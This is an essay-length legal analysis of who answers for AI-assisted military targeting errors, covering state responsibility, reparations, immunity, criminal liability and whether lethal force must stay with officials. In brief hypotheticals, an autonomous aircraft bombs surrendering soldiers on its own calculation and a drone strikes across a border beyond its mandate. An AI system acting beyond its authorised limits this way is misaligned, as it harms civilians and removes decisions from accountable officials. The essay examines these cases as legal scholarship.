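Suppose that, a year before the strike, testers reported that the software did not warn users about old images, but nobody told the officer. The officer may have acted reasonably on the information available, but the testers and the officials who received their report are also part of the state. A claimant could therefore argue that the breach was the decision to keep using the software without fixing it or adding a check.

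Boutin argues that states have duties before they deploy an AI system, and that "wilful blindness" is no excuse for failing to test the system or question its supplier. A state can breach these duties before anyone fires a missile, because state responsibility does not require actual damage.

The government apparently already had the information that could have prevented the Minab strike, in the analyst's note that the news site The Decoder mentions and in the warnings that The New Arab reports. That would make it harder to present the strike as a reasonable mistake. Lawyers would still have to show that connecting the systems or heeding the warnings was feasible, but a government cannot rely on the fact that one office lacked information if the government caused this by keeping the information in another office.

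### Excuses that rarely work in war

The International Law Commission lists circumstances that can excuse a breach, but few would help the state in the school case. A state that fights in self-defence must still obey the law of war. It generally cannot plead military necessity, because the rules on attacks already take military needs into account. It also cannot excuse the strike on the ground that its own law permitted it.

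The most plausible excuse for an AI failure is *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance materially impossible. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually put simple mechanical malfunctions in this category but distinguish them from design faults. If a sound missile's fin snaps in flight and the missile lands on a school, the state may have an excuse. Software that labels every converted barracks as military has a design fault, because it is working as its developers built it and would produce the same result in the next test.

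The excuse also fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. An army that leaves nine-year-old images in its database has probably helped to cause the situation, and one that deploys a model with a known weakness has arguably accepted the risk. Even if the excuse is valid, the state may still have to pay compensation for material losses.

### What the state owes

A responsible state must stop any continuing breach and, where circumstances require it, offer guarantees that the breach will not happen again. It must also make full reparation for the injury. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) distinguish restitution, compensation and satisfaction as forms of reparation. In the school example, the state could rebuild the school as restitution and pay compensation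 for deaths, injuries and medical care. It could give satisfaction through a formal acknowledgement and an apology. To prevent another such strike, it might withdraw the software until engineers had corrected the old records and added a warning.

US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These measures may prevent another such strike, but the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when it introduced them. Families therefore had no legal basis for insisting on the changes.

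States often pay *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour and without admitting a legal duty. After an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed. In 1996 it had agreed to pay $300,000 for each wage-earning victim of Iran Air Flight 655, which the *Vincennes* shot down, and $150,000 for each of the other victims. Iran had by then sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, whereas the Kunduz families had no comparable lawsuit to support them.

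Pacholska warns against treating such payments as evidence that an attack was lawful, because states also make them after obvious violations. The payments can help a family quickly, but they do not settle whether the attack was lawful. The international claim usually belongs to the victims' state, which may settle it for political reasons or keep any compensation. The commission's articles allow for duties owed directly to individuals but do not provide a court where individuals can enforce those duties.

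### When the model belongs to an ally

Suppose instead that an ally built the model and supplied the list containing the school. The attacking state still answers for its own strike, because its officer had to verify the target no matter who supplied it. The ally's responsibility depends on what it contributed and what it knew.

Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the assisting state knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. Under the commission's commentary, the assisting state must also intend to facilitate the wrongful conduct. An ally that shares a flawed model in good faith will therefore usually not be responsible under this rule.

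In Boutin's example, an ally supplies proposed targets that still need checking, and its partner attacks them without adequate human approval. If repeated mistakes make the ally aware of this and it keeps supplying targets, it may share responsibility. The duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions may go further, since Boutin applies it to what a state should have known as well as what it knew. An ally could then be at fault for ignoring the repeated mistakes, even if it never intended to help with an unlawful attack.

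If the ally places analysts at the attacking state's disposal and they exercise that state's governmental authority, Article 6 attributes their conduct to the attacking state. Lending a model does not transfer responsibility for the people who built it, because a model is not an organ. If both states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the victims' state may pursue either, but it cannot recover more than the full loss.

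Such a case may be harder to prove than to state because the attacking state has the record of the approval, the ally has the training data and test results, and each can refuse to disclose the other's secrets. The International Court of Justice also refuses to decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction, so a claim against the ally alone for assisting the attack could fail. Coalition partners could reduce the problem of proof by agreeing, before they share a model, to keep evidence and give it to a joint investigation.

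### Why a valid claim may never reach judgment

State immunity generally prevents the courts of one country from judging another country's military acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity from civil claims in Italian courts over Nazi war crimes, despite the gravity of those crimes. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (November 2026) reported that the Iranian government had submitted evidence about Minab to courts in the United States and four European countries. State immunity would also be an obstacle to civil claims against the United States in Europe. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States has ended the treaty that Iran used in earlier cases.

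Victims may instead sue a state in its own courts, where foreign-state immunity does not apply. But American law excludes most claims arising from combat, and judges may refuse to review military decisions. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners denied any connection with terrorism or chemical weapons, but the court held that the decision to strike was a political question that courts could not review. A court might dismiss a suit over an AI targeting error for the same reason, even if the victim's family could prove exactly how the software erred.

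In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled farmstead in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the government had not adequately shown why its forces considered the farmstead a military target. This approach helps victims when records are missing, because the state that should have kept the records bears the consequences. It would also give armies a financial reason to save AI recommendations that they could not reconstruct later.

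*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Victims' Rights* (Rinaudo, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons risk weakening victims' access to remedies, and that meaningful human control is a partial safeguard. A person who actually made the decision can give evidence about what happened, but a court that lacks jurisdiction will not hear it, so human control cannot replace a right to sue.

#### The double black box

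Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes an existing secrecy problem worse. Outsiders cannot see many national security decisions, so democracies rely on people with access to secrets, such as legislative committees, inspectors and government lawyers, to check them. If a decision rests on an opaque AI system, these people may see the file and still not understand the system's recommendation. Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who might have found the system's flaws.

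The two problems reinforce each other. An inspector with security clearance might open the file on the school and find only a label and a score. To learn whether the software often mistakes schools for barracks, the inspector would have to ask the agency under inspection for the software's test results and perhaps for access to the model.

Minab shows that ordinary secrecy can be enough to prevent outside scrutiny of an attack. According to the Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, but after more than 120 days it had not formally released its findings. Finding the outdated record did not require understanding a neural network, and an explainable system would have helped outsiders very little while the government withheld the investigation. Deeks's argument is stronger for a target chosen only because a model found a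 pattern in someone's phone data, since releasing the file might still not explain the choice.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, considers the existing rules on command and state responsibility sufficient and would focus on predictability, training and discipline. This position is reasonable for attribution, where the law is already clear, but it offers much less to a family if the defendant has legal immunity or if their children died through an honest mistake.

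#### Strict liability

Rebecca Crootof, another American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should answer for serious violations by autonomous weapons without proof of fault. Space law has a precedent in a 1972 convention, which makes a state that launches an object into space absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. Canada invoked the convention after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over its territory, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

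In the school case, strict liability would remove the dispute about what the officer or the testers should have known. It would also make an army pay for errors it can predict in total but not individually. However, Boutin points out that this would need new rules and suggests discussing them in the CCW, where any reluctant military power could block them.

Opponents can also argue that the law of war permits some attacks that kill civilians, so automatic liability would penalise lawful conduct. A treaty could address this by separating payment from blame, as governments already do with *ex gratia* payments. A more serious problem is that liability for autonomous weapons alone would encourage armies to add an officer who approves every strike without examining it, or to use a less accurate weapon that falls outside the rule. It would be better to base liability on the harm than on the weapon's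 degree of autonomy.

#### Compensation without fault

A fund could pay families once they show that a state's attack killed or injured civilians. Families would not need to know whether AI was involved, which makes this the most practical remedy for people without access to military records. The state could pay while an investigation continued, and accepting the money should not end a family's right to seek a finding of responsibility.

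The main risk of compensation is that governments would pay it instead of preventing errors. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death, ten mistaken strikes that each killed ten people would cost a government $600,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile. At $150,000 per death, they would cost $15 million. Even that might not change how a rich military behaves, so compensation needs to come with an investigation.

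#### Mandatory investigation

States must already investigate alleged war crimes by their forces. According to Just Security, this duty covers credible allegations of serious violations, and American military rules require units to report and investigate possible violations. But if commanders classify a strike as an honest mistake at the outset, they may never investigate it properly. Requiring an inquiry whenever an attack kills civilians or hits a protected building would avoid this.

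If military commanders cannot fully investigate every death during a major war, they could begin with a short review of each and reserve a full inquiry for cases with many deaths, conflicting records or signs of a software fault. Repeated small errors by the same model should also lead to a full inquiry, since a review of a single case might miss the pattern.

Speed and independence are harder to guarantee. KEYT reported that investigators submitted their findings on Minab to Central Command in April, and that an official later attributed the delay to the need to examine failures going back years. That may justify continuing the inquiry, but it does not explain why the public could not have interim findings. An independent body with a deadline could publish the basic facts first while protecting sensitive sources and methods.

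#### Disclosure to legislatures

On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reports. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar request. Letters from individual legislators have little force because the department can delay its answer or withhold the evidence behind it.

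Deeks has suggested that Congress might regulate high-risk national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, by requiring presidential approval and notification to selected committees. For targeting systems, such a law could require the military to report approved uses, known faults, major updates and civilian harm. The committees would then learn about a dangerous system before a scandal forced the government to discuss it.

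Governments object that disclosure could help enemies deceive their systems. Closed hearings reduce this danger, but they leave the public dependent on legislators who may lack technical knowledge or prefer not to challenge a popular war. The military could publish totals for civilian deaths and completed investigations without revealing how a model recognises a target. Committees would also need technical staff with the power to test the models, so that they don't have to rely on the error rates the military reports.

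## Whether individuals can be held criminally responsible

A state can owe reparation even where no individual is guilty, but to convict, a criminal court must find that a particular person committed a forbidden act, usually with a guilty state of mind. Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous weapon carries out an attack, there may be no such person. They call this a responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes a wrongful death but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

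### The argument that no one is left

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Sometimes nobody is at fault and society bears the cost, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, where signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

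Matthias then imagined a vehicle on Mars that steers itself and learns from images of the ground it has crossed. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that he gave no wrong command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered on Mars. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

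Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this reasoning to war in a paper that happens to share the title *Killer Robots* with Article 36's later report. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument has five premises:

1. A war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
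2. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control.
3. The programmers do not control the weapon, because a system that learns may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
4. The commander does not control it, because the weapon chooses its own targets and its orders do not determine its choices.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility, because punishment requires an offender who can suffer.

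Conclusion: no one is left, so it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to be in control but is too young to be held responsible.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges premise 5. Even if its argument is sound, it would not help a prosecutor today, because only individuals can commit war crimes under international criminal law, as the Geneva Graduate Institute points out.

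Sparrow accepts that premise 3 fails if the programmers were negligent. The premise is also weaker for a system that stops learning before deployment, because testers can then measure the behavior of the same version that will be used, though not in every situation.

Premise 4 is doubtful for current weapons. A commander who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible when they do. Sparrow concedes that existing autonomous weapons are similar, and aims the argument at future machines that make choices in a much stronger sense. But the commander still decides whether to launch those machines. Not knowing what a weapon will do is normally a reason not to launch it, and a commander who launches it anyway has made a choice that others can fairly condemn.

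The argument also depends on a complete list of suspects, but its list omits the people who tested the weapon, reviewed its legality, set the pace of the attacks and authorised its purchase.

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But the problem would return in another form if a fighter pilot had to rely on software that labels aircraft as friends or enemies. Most military AI today raises it in this second form.

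### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Convicting someone of a war crime requires a mental element and a prohibited act connected to an armed conflict, so moral blame alone is not enough.

The act is the easier element of the crime to prove. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, concludes that whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack performs the attack, even if an algorithm picks the wrong target. On this view, a defendant cannot argue that the machine carried out the attack.

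The mental element is harder to prove. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. The ICC's list of the elements of each crime applies this requirement to the target as well as the attack, so the attacker must have meant to attack civilians.

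The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less strict. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, it required an intentional attack but accepted recklessness about who the victims were. It was enough that the attacker "should have been aware of the civilian status" of the person attacked. A Bosnian court later followed this approach. Gaeta finds that ICC prosecutors can charge an attack made without intent to hit civilians only if it was disproportionate and took place in an international conflict. Firing into a town without aiming at a military target would not seem to qualify, although the law of war forbids it.

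Marta Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argues that a test based on risk, known as recklessness or, in many European systems, *dolus eventualis*, would better describe the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. But Bo finds that even this lower test would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because the machine changes what the person perceives and understands. For example, an operator who sees only a high-confidence recommendation may never become aware of the risk.

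### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they did not order, so it may seem to solve the problem. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, superiors are liable only if they had effective control over their subordinates, knew of the subordinates' crimes or were culpably unaware of them, and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. For military commanders, "should have known" is enough, which is much easier for prosecutors to prove than intent.

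Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, defend extending command responsibility to autonomous weapons. In the summary given by Spadaro (2023) in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, they argue that a commander can direct, limit or withdraw such a weapon much as they would a soldier. Spadaro replies that commanders do this with every weapon, including howitzers, which nobody considers subordinates. ICC judges have listed signs of effective control that make little sense for a machine, such as the power to promote and discipline people.

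Spadaro's stronger objection is that command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a complete crime, including its mental element. A machine cannot commit a crime, and adding a human operator may not help. An operator who approves a strike on a civilian in good faith, even carelessly, commits no war crime. A careless commander can then escape liability under Article 28 because there was no crime to prevent.

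A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it will attack civilians is directly guilty, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. West is right that AI changes nothing in such a case. West would also hold commanders liable for a resulting war crime if they did not reasonably understand the weapon or used it for the wrong purpose. These are good tests of fault, but a commander can fail both through carelessness, which does not satisfy Article 30.

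### Four people behind one death

In the earlier mass-screening example, software flagged 1,890 people in a city, only 900 of whom were lawful targets. Suppose a missile killed one of the other 990, a teacher, in her home. Bo (2025) reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving AI targeting, so any answer about who is criminally responsible for her death is partly a prediction.

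#### The operator who approved without looking

The operator approved the strike without opening the teacher's file. If the operator believed that the software was nearly always right, the ICC would probably acquit, because the operator neither meant to attack a civilian nor knew that the strike would do so. A court that followed *Galić* might convict, because a glance at the file could have revealed the mistake. The case for conviction would be stronger if the operator had seen figures showing that half the names were wrong and continued anyway.

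The operator of an autonomous weapon may be at fault for failing to act. Bo's *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) describes a hypothetical weapon that is meant to attack tanks but heads for a bus full of civilians, while its operator fails to stop it. Under a test of recklessness, it matters a great deal whether the operator foresaw the danger or never noticed it. Bo expects prosecutions to move towards such failures to act as supervision becomes the main human task.

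Many countries punish careless killing on the road. Gaeta mentions a driver in California whose Tesla ran a red light in 2019 with Autopilot on and killed two people. A court convicted the driver, who was supposed to be watching the road. The Rome Statute has no equivalent crime for careless killing in an attack, though a national military court might still punish the operator for neglect of duty, a much less serious charge than a war crime.

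#### The commander who set an impossible rate

The commander ordered one officer to clear the whole list in a single shift, at about 20 seconds per name. Suppose the commander knew the software's error rate. If the army attacks ten people chosen at random from the unchecked list, the chance that all ten are lawful targets is about 0.476¹⁰, or 0.06 percent. The commander would therefore have been practically certain that the order would lead to attacks on civilians. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. The officer's innocence would not protect the commander, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that person is not guilty.

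The defence would answer that the commander wanted to kill only fighters and did not know that this woman was a teacher. It could add that, on the prosecutor's argument, every commander of a large air campaign would "know" that civilians will be attacked by mistake. Even with an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of 1,000 strikes without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. A court would need to separate the two cases, and could ask how likely a mistake was for each target and whether the commander had removed a check that would have caught it. On both points the commander with the impossible rate looks guilty, but it is uncertain whether the ICC would accept this as intent.

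If the commander never asked about the error rate, the case against them is even weaker. Only Article 28 of the Rome Statute allows a commander to be convicted because they "should have known", and it requires that the officer committed a crime.

#### The engineer who hid a fault

The engineer knew that the software confused teachers with fighters because both made many short calls, and deleted this finding from the test report to protect a contract. The engineer may be the most morally blameworthy of the four, since the operator and the commander might have acted differently if they had known.

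The engineer would nevertheless be hard to prosecute for war crimes. Gaeta argues that programmers usually work in peacetime and without a link to any particular conflict, so in principle they cannot commit war crimes. Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers keep some control over how a weapon behaves even after they hand it over, so they could be liable if they foresaw the crime. Bo's argument is stronger if the engineer was updating the software during the war. But under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is generally liable only if they meant to make it easier, and this engineer's purpose was to keep a customer. National charges such as fraud or manslaughter would probably be more promising.

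Gaeta also raises the possibility of a new law that would make the duty to review new weapons a personal one, so that an official who seriously neglected it could be prosecuted.

#### The minister who authorised the system

A minister who approved the software after honest tests and required careful human review has committed no crime, even if soldiers later ignored the requirement. That changes if the minister read a report that half the approved targets were civilians and then extended the programme. Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), notes that the doctrine of command responsibility extends to senior civilian leaders of the armed forces.

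For civilian superiors, however, Article 28 requires that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A minister who avoided asking questions may therefore escape liability. A minister who personally approves strikes, as the American defence secretary sometimes does, might count as effectively acting as a military commander, to whom the stricter "should have known" standard applies. In either case, the prosecutor must still prove that a subordinate committed a crime.

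### Command responsibility as a model for control

Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses command responsibility to define what human control should mean. Commanders must train their forces, set limits and investigate possible violations. In Miller's view, a weapon is under meaningful human control if its design lets commanders understand its capabilities and explain them to their forces, limit at least where and when it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected.

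This avoids Spadaro's objection because Miller uses the doctrine to set design standards, which does not require the weapon to be a subordinate. It also gives investigators something to check. If the commander above the valley released a munition beside a busy road despite having test results showing that it often mistook lorries for tanks, the commander clearly failed, whether or not a court calls that failure a crime.

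Miller also thinks that the doctrine removes most of the responsibility gap, because a completely unforeseeable failure can happen only once. Afterwards the commander must investigate, and risks prosecution for continuing to use the weapon without doing so. This is persuasive for a single bomb with a faulty guidance system, but identical weapons share their software, so one flaw can cause hundreds of wrongful attacks on the same night, before anyone has investigated the first. An update may also introduce a new flaw that the last investigation could not have found. If the first failure was not a crime, neglecting to investigate it is not in itself a failure to punish a crime under Article 28. Legally, the first failure mainly gives the commander knowledge, which makes direct liability for the next launch easier to prove.

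### Deaths without a guilty party

The most common reply to the responsibility gap argument is to dispute premise 1. Many civilians die in wars without anyone committing a crime, whether in proportionate attacks or through malfunctions and honest mistakes. Kevin Jon Heller therefore argues that the gap AI creates is worrying only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. West makes a similar point and calls the concern "overblown".

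A death without a conviction is not enough to show a gap in responsibility. If the attack was lawful, there is no wrong for anyone to answer for. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, and objects only to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

Bo responds that the existing gap in criminal responsibility is avoidable. The law mainly punishes intended harm, governments seldom prosecute unintended harm, and calling an incident a "mistake" can hide failures that people could have prevented. It is hard to measure whether AI widens the gap because armies publish few statistics on human targeting errors.

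The teacher's death shows where the two sides differ. If analysts had studied her file for two days and still mistaken her for a fighter, her death might have been nobody's fault, whether or not they had used AI. In the example, one person didn't check the file, another made checking it impossible and a third hid the reason to check. All three can be blamed, so this is not the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. But their criminal liability depends on intent, and each may have a defence.

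### Blame for the person who approved

The operator is the easiest of the four to identify, because the log contains a name and a time. Bo cites Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied aviation accidents and found that pilots were still blamed as automated systems took over more of the flying. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it.

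Even a diligent, careful officer can be in this position. In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, described an officer with 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI had recommended. The officer has never met the analysts behind the recommendation, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to give an opinion. Published Australian doctrine sets no standard for the decision. The Cove reminds its readers that they can say no, which is important, but an officer who refuses every target that can't be checked in 90 seconds may soon be replaced by someone more willing to approve them.

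An officer who approves targets at a rate set by a commander has some protection from a war crimes conviction, because conviction requires intent, but much less from dismissal or public disgrace. Lowering the requirement to recklessness would make the commander easier to convict, but the officer easier still, because the officer's approval is on record. If states create such an offence, liability should therefore depend on what each person knew and could have changed. The officer could have opened a file or refused a target, but only superiors could have allowed ten minutes for each name. Investigators will identify those superiors only if the records include the order that set the rate.

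## Lethal force as a public function that officials must exercise

Premise 4 of the argument for human command concerns who may order an attack, rather than how courts deal with an unlawful one afterwards. Under this premise, killing in a state's name is a public act, like sentencing a criminal, that only an accountable official can perform.

### Internal and external sovereignty

Internal sovereignty concerns who may exercise the power of the state. External sovereignty is a state's freedom from direction by other states. Governments usually mean external sovereignty when they cite sovereignty to oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons.

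The argument about public acts concerns internal sovereignty, which requires that a state's own officials hold the power to decide. External sovereignty is freedom from foreign direction, and a state can have either kind without the other. A country that lets its own software order strikes is still free of foreign direction, but its officials have given up their power. If a country's general studies every target but may strike only with an ally's permission, its officials still make the decisions, but the state isn't free to act on them.

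### What governments may not hand to contractors

Lawyers and philosophers developed this argument about private soldiers and prison guards before anyone applied it to AI. Cordelli's *Wrong of mercenarism* reports that in 2020 there were almost twice as many private contractors as American soldiers in Afghanistan. Military firms began with catering and logistics but gradually took on combat tasks that governments had considered their own.

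A 1998 American act defines an "inherently governmental" function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in 2011 lists combat and the command of military forces as examples. Under the act, contractors may normally gather information for officials and give them recommendations, which is also what decision-support software does. But the guidance warns that a contractor's work can come so close to the final decision that it effectively pre-empts the official's discretion.

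If a company's analysts had sent an army lists of suspected fighters and an officer had approved each name in 20 seconds, an auditor could reasonably have concluded that the company was choosing the targets. The American rules do not treat government-owned software as a contractor, but an official with no discretion left is in the same position whether the list came from a company or a program.

In 2008, 17 states, including the United States and China, agreed on the Montreux Document, a non-binding text that sets out how international law applies to private military companies. Under the document, states are not to hire these companies for tasks that the law of war explicitly assigns to a state agent. One example is running a prisoner-of-war camp, which the Third Geneva Convention places under a commissioned officer of the regular armed forces. The document is less strict about combat, recommending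 that states consider, before contracting out a service, whether it could draw contractors into the fighting.

The rule on prison camps counts against the claim that existing law reserves each decision to attack for an official. It shows that states could reserve a task for an officer when they wanted to, but Additional Protocol I gives the duty of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", without specifying their rank or employer.

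History does not settle whether officials must exercise lethal force themselves. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Reclaiming the Public*, point out that the East India Company exercised sovereign powers, and that governments authorised private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels well into the nineteenth century. They oppose privatised force but accept that they need a better reason than tradition.

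### The Israeli prison ruling

In 2004 Israel's parliament authorised a private company to build and run one prison. In *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), the Supreme Court of Israel struck down the law by eight votes to one. Although the judges assumed it was unproven that private prisons treat inmates worse, most held that the transfer of power by itself violated the inmates' right to liberty, because a business seeking profit would use force that only a public interest can justify.

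The court's president, Dorit Beinisch, gave two reasons for the state's monopoly on organised force. Force has democratic legitimacy only when the state's own organs use it to further the public interest. Those organs are also subject to public law and a civil service ethos, which reduces the danger of abuse. Beinisch placed the army in the same framework as the prison service, since both take their orders from the elected government.

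The company argued that it was merely assisting the state. Beinisch disagreed because the company's guards would have to use discretion in unexpected situations and decide quickly, so officials could review their decisions only afterwards. Officials would have the same difficulty with a weapon that selects its target in seconds.

Justice Levy, the lone dissenter, replied that the state had exchanged its powers for powers of supervision rather than giving them up, and that the court should wait to see how the prison worked. A defender of autonomous weapons could make the same argument for a human supervisor with an off switch. The argument is weaker for weapons. A prison inspector can release someone whom the guards have wrongly put in isolation, but a weapon's supervisor may learn of a mistake only after someone has died.

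The ruling is hard to apply to machines because it relies so heavily on the profit motive. The 2010 essay *Constitutional limits to privatization* argues that the judgment would have been more legitimate if it had rested on a constitutional ban on privatising "core" governmental powers instead of on inmates' rights. Such a ban could apply to anything that takes a core power away from officials, whether or not profit is involved.

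### When an act counts as the state's own

Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, argue that a mercenary can do exactly what a state orders without carrying out the state's order. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, sets out their reasoning before criticising it. On their account, orders leave gaps, so whoever carries them out has to use judgement. Private agents, however conscientious, fill the gaps from their own point of view, while officials defer to that of the political community. Officials can do this because they belong to a shared practice of working out what the public interest requires, and because politicians can guide that practice and intervene in it.

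Dorfman and Harel use attribution in a different sense from the law of state responsibility, under which a contractor's killing can count as the state's act. They mean that citizens can regard an act as done in their name and ought to take some responsibility for it. *Soldiers as Public Officials* uses a similar idea to explain why an enemy may not prosecute soldiers for their acts of war, which belong to the state and not to the individual.

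Volokh, an American law professor who favours judging institutions by their results, doubts that anyone can act from the viewpoint of millions of citizens who disagree. He also points out that Dorfman and Harel allow an exception that may undermine their rule, since they let a state shield bodies such as election commissions from politicians when this serves the public better. They need to explain why a parliament could not shield a contractor or a targeting system for the same reason. They also accept that a company's employees could count as officials if the company gave up its own purposes and deferred to the state, though they call this case "fantastic". Fabre (2010), in *In Defence of Mercenarism*, argues that hiring soldiers is not inherently objectionable under certain conditions.

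The legal philosopher John Gardner shared the worry about privatisation but thought it futile to look for acts that by definition only a state can perform. In remarks discussed in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, he warned that many separate transfers of power, each efficient, could together change who governs.

Gardner was writing about corporations, but the warning applies well to armed machines. A government that wants to fire on protesters needs soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse. If machines replace those soldiers one unit at a time, each purchase may save money and lives, but a ruler will eventually need far fewer people's cooperation to use force at home. Even citizens who reject Dorfman and Harel's theory therefore have a reason to keep people in the armed forces.

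### Whether the argument applies to machines

The comparison with contractors fails in two respects. Unlike a weapon, a contractor has interests of its own, such as winning the next contract, although the weapon's supplier has interests too. A weapon is also state property. Nobody thinks an air force privatises war when it fires a cruise missile, because the missile carries out a choice an officer has already made.

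Dorfman and Harel's account of gaps in orders applies to machines too, although in one sense a machine defers better than any soldier because it has no point of view to substitute for the state's. An order to attack a particular bridge leaves little open, and the weapon is simply a tool. But if a government orders its forces to weaken the enemy's supply lines without ruining the region's economy, someone has to decide which bridges are worth destroying.

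Suppose software ranks 200 bridges as targets and a general approves the first. An opposition member later asks in parliament why the air force destroyed a bridge that farmers also used. The minister might answer that most of the enemy's ammunition crossed it, and that the government considered stopping the ammunition worth the damage to the harvest. Parliament can then criticise that choice. But if the minister can say only that the software ranked the bridge first, no official decided that the ammunition mattered more than the harvest, even though the general approved the strike and the state is legally responsible for it.

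Writing about civilian government, Bateman (2019) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* that public law assumes that whoever exercises a legal power can understand the law and that clear reasons can be given for the result. A general's hunch, like an algorithm's output, is hard to explain, but parliament can question the general, and the government can dismiss the general if the hunches prove bad.

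*Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), a chapter of Dorfman and Harel's book, argues that a decision is public only if it is transparent and open to participation and challenge, and that AI algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons. This test is too strict for military targeting. No army debates its targets in public beforehand, so most human decisions to attack would also fail. A more workable condition is that the people entitled to overrule a decision, such as a superior officer or a committee with access to secrets, can find out the reasons for it.

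Their theory also makes citizens' views relevant. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people who objected to it on principle were not generally more hostile to the other five uses, which included lethal strikes with a person in the loop. A government that deployed fully autonomous weapons would therefore have the weakest claim to be acting from its citizens' point of view, though that could change if public opinion changed.

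Applied to machines, the argument supports a narrower claim than premise 4 seems to make. Officials need not approve every shot, but they must settle the questions of value that their orders leave open. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic gun meets this requirement because the navy has already decided that incoming missiles should be shot down. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a stranger's name as a target does not meet it, whatever the officer's rank, unless someone else in the chain of command has judged the evidence against that person.

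### Presidents and parliaments

Constitutions also determine which official must decide. The US president is commander-in-chief, but only Congress can declare war. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the armed forces generally need parliament's approval for armed missions abroad. Neither arrangement requires politicians to pick targets. Authority passes down the chain of command, and each level may decide only what the level above has delegated to it.

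Autonomous weapons can upset this division if their choice of target has consequences beyond the authority of the person who launched them. For example, a parliament might approve a mission inside one country. A commander releases drones to hunt for missile launchers, and one drone follows a launcher across the border and destroys it. The launcher is a valid type of target, but the strike may start a war with a second country without approval from anyone entitled to give it. The border must therefore be a limit that neither the weapon nor its commander can change.

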